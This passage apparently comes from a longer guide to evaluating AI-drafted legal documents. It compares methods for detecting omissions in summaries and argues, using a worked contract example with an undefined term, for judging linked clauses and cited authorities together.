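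Units can also be too small. Tan, Grail and Quartey (2024), in *Towards an Automated Pointwise Evaluation Metric for Generated Long-Form Legal Summaries*, give the example of a sentence in which an appeal court disagrees with a lower court's conclusion that some online listings were not aimed at British consumers. If a program splits the sentence into single clauses, the rejected conclusion appears in one of them as a fact. Tan and colleagues therefore use longer points. For the same reason, an evaluator who cuts excerpts from a legal text should make sure each excerpt shows who made the statements in it.

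Their method matches the points in an AI summary of a judgment with those in the UK Supreme Court's press summary, which is two or three pages long. Any point in the press summary without a match counts as an omission. The table shows how the four methods find omissions and how well the methods, or the models tested with them, performed.

| Method | How it finds omissions | Result |
|---|---|---|
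| LeMAJ, by Enguehard and colleagues | A language model adds points that the answer should have included | Correlation with experts' scores of 0.26 and 0.70 for correctness, and 0.37 and 0.35 for relevance, on two datasets |
| DeCE, as described in *Thomson* | A language model checks the answer against criteria from reference material | Correlations of 0.78 and 0.76 with four legal experts |
| Checklists, by Ruan and colleagues | An item has an entry in the reference but not in the output | Best F1 score of 16.5% for case summaries and 7.9% for statements of facts |
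| Matched points, by Tan and colleagues | A point in the reference has no match in the summary | Correlation of 0.94 with scores that people produced by hand |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each comes from a different test. LeMAJ's correlation of 0.70 for correctness comes from a set of 170 answers, 20 of which the researchers deliberately made wrong or partly wrong. The 0.94 comes from 20 summaries of four cases, which people also scored by counting matching points by hand. It shows that a program can reproduce that count, but not that the count agrees with a lawyer's overall judgment. The F1 scores measure how well AI models wrote, not how accurate the checklists are.

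The lawyer with two memoranda usually has no reference to check them against, since a reliable expert answer would make both drafts unnecessary. She can use an expert-written checklist for that type of document, but someone must still decide what each item should say in this case. LeMAJ can work without a reference, but it relies on a language model to detect what is missing. Tan and colleagues warn that matching points suits texts with an objective standard for what they should contain, and works less well for arguments about a disputed issue. A press summary comes closer to having such a standard than advice to a client does.

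### Better clauses in a worse contract

Whether a document is judged by units or by excerpts, several sound passages can add up to an unsound document. Suppose a company is buying an online system to store its customers' details, at £200,000 a year. The contract is meant to cap the supplier's liability at one year's fees, with no cap if the supplier loses the company's data. Two AI systems each draft the contract, and the company's lawyer compares four pairs of aligned clauses.

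| Clause | Draft A | Draft B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Defines "Customer Data" clearly as everything stored in the system | Gives the same definition in a long sentence | A |
| Security | Lists the steps the supplier must take to protect Customer Data | Requires the same steps in denser prose | A |
| Liability | Short and clear: one year's fees, with no cap for loss of "Client Records" | Wordy: one year's fees, with no cap for loss of "Customer Data" | A |
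| Termination | Tells the supplier to return all Customer Data within 30 days | Requires the same, less clearly | A |

Draft A wins all four comparisons, but it never defines "Client Records". If hackers steal the customers' details and the company loses £1.5 million, the supplier can argue that Client Records means something narrower, such as the company's own account records, so the cap applies. The company would then recover £200,000, whereas under draft B it can claim the full £1.5 million. A court might well decide that the two terms in draft A mean the same thing, but the company would have to pay legal fees to argue the point.

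The lawyer could notice the different wording when she compares the liability clauses. But neither clause shows which term the contract defines, and "Client Records" is a sensible phrase. She has to read the liability clause alongside the definitions in the same draft.

A random sample would rarely even include both clauses. If the full contract has 40 clauses and the evaluator samples ten, the chance that the definitions and the liability clause are both among them is

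(10/40) × (9/39) = 5.8%

She would see at least one of them 44% of the time, but she needs to see both. Sampling half the contract would raise the chance of that to only 24%.

Scoring the contract unit by unit might not help either. One lawyer whom Enguehard and colleagues interviewed looks at how separate provisions and definitions relate. But LeMAJ tags one point at a time, and none of its tags records a conflict between two points. Each statement in draft A accurately describes its clause.

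The solution is to compare linked clauses as a group. The evaluator shows the lawyer the definition, the security clause and the liability clause from both drafts side by side and asks, "If hackers steal the customers' details, how much can the company recover?" The lawyer can then see that draft B is safer. She should weigh this answer by what is at stake. Counting it as one more vote would leave draft A ahead by four to one, even though £1.3 million matters more than four clauses that read slightly better.

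### Finding the links

Forty clauses make 780 possible pairs, too many to read. But most links between clauses are visible in the text. A program can list every defined term and every clause that uses it, follow cross-references, and flag capitalised phrases that have no definition. It would find "Client Records" without any comparison. A lawyer can then check the links that involve money, liability or deadlines.

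A memorandum has fewer such traces, and both drafts may omit the most important passage. Suppose draft A advises a client that it can recover its lost profits and cites three trial court decisions in support, but the state's highest court has since ruled the other way. The paragraph describes the cases accurately and reads well, but the advice is wrong. If draft B discusses the later ruling, an aligned comparison may bring it to the lawyer's attention. If neither draft does, she will catch the error only if she already knows about the ruling or finds it by searching the case law.

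*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging each legal claim together with the authorities cited for it. The judge checks that each authority exists, supports the claim, comes from the right jurisdiction and period, and is still good law. Claims also have weights that reflect the risk to the user:

weighted error = weight of the faulty claims / weight of all the claims

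If a memorandum makes four background claims with a weight of 1 each and a claim about lost profits with a weight of 6, an error in only the lost-profits claim gives a weighted error of 6/10, or 60%. Counting claims equally would give 20%. The proposal also includes a veto for any response that presents an unsafe, unsupported claim as settled. Checking each cited authority may not reveal a leading case that the draft omits, so the judge also needs an independent list of the leading cases.

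The table lists the passages that a lawyer should judge together. The last row covers the earlier example of a memorandum that recommends suing after the deadline.

| Read together | Question for the judge | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A definition and every clause that uses the term | Does the term mean the same thing each time? | "Client Records" in place of "Customer Data" |
| A duty and the clause on liability for breaking it | What can the client recover if the other side fails? | A duty to protect data, with a cap on the loss |
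| A liability cap and the payment clause | How much is the cap in money? | A cap set by fees that the contract never fixes |
| A legal claim and the authorities cited for it | Do these cases support the claim here and now? | An overruled case, or one from another jurisdiction |
| A legal claim and an independent list of leading cases | Is there a binding decision that the draft ignores? | A missing controlling authority |
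| A deadline and the recommended plan | Can the client still do this in time? | Advice to sue in June when the deadline is in March |

Linked comparisons take longer than ordinary ones because the lawyer reads several passages from each draft before she answers. One lawyer also has to see the whole group, so the judgments are less independent than when excerpts are divided among judges. If she has time for ten ordinary comparisons, it may be better to replace four of them with two linked ones, chosen by how much the client could lose.
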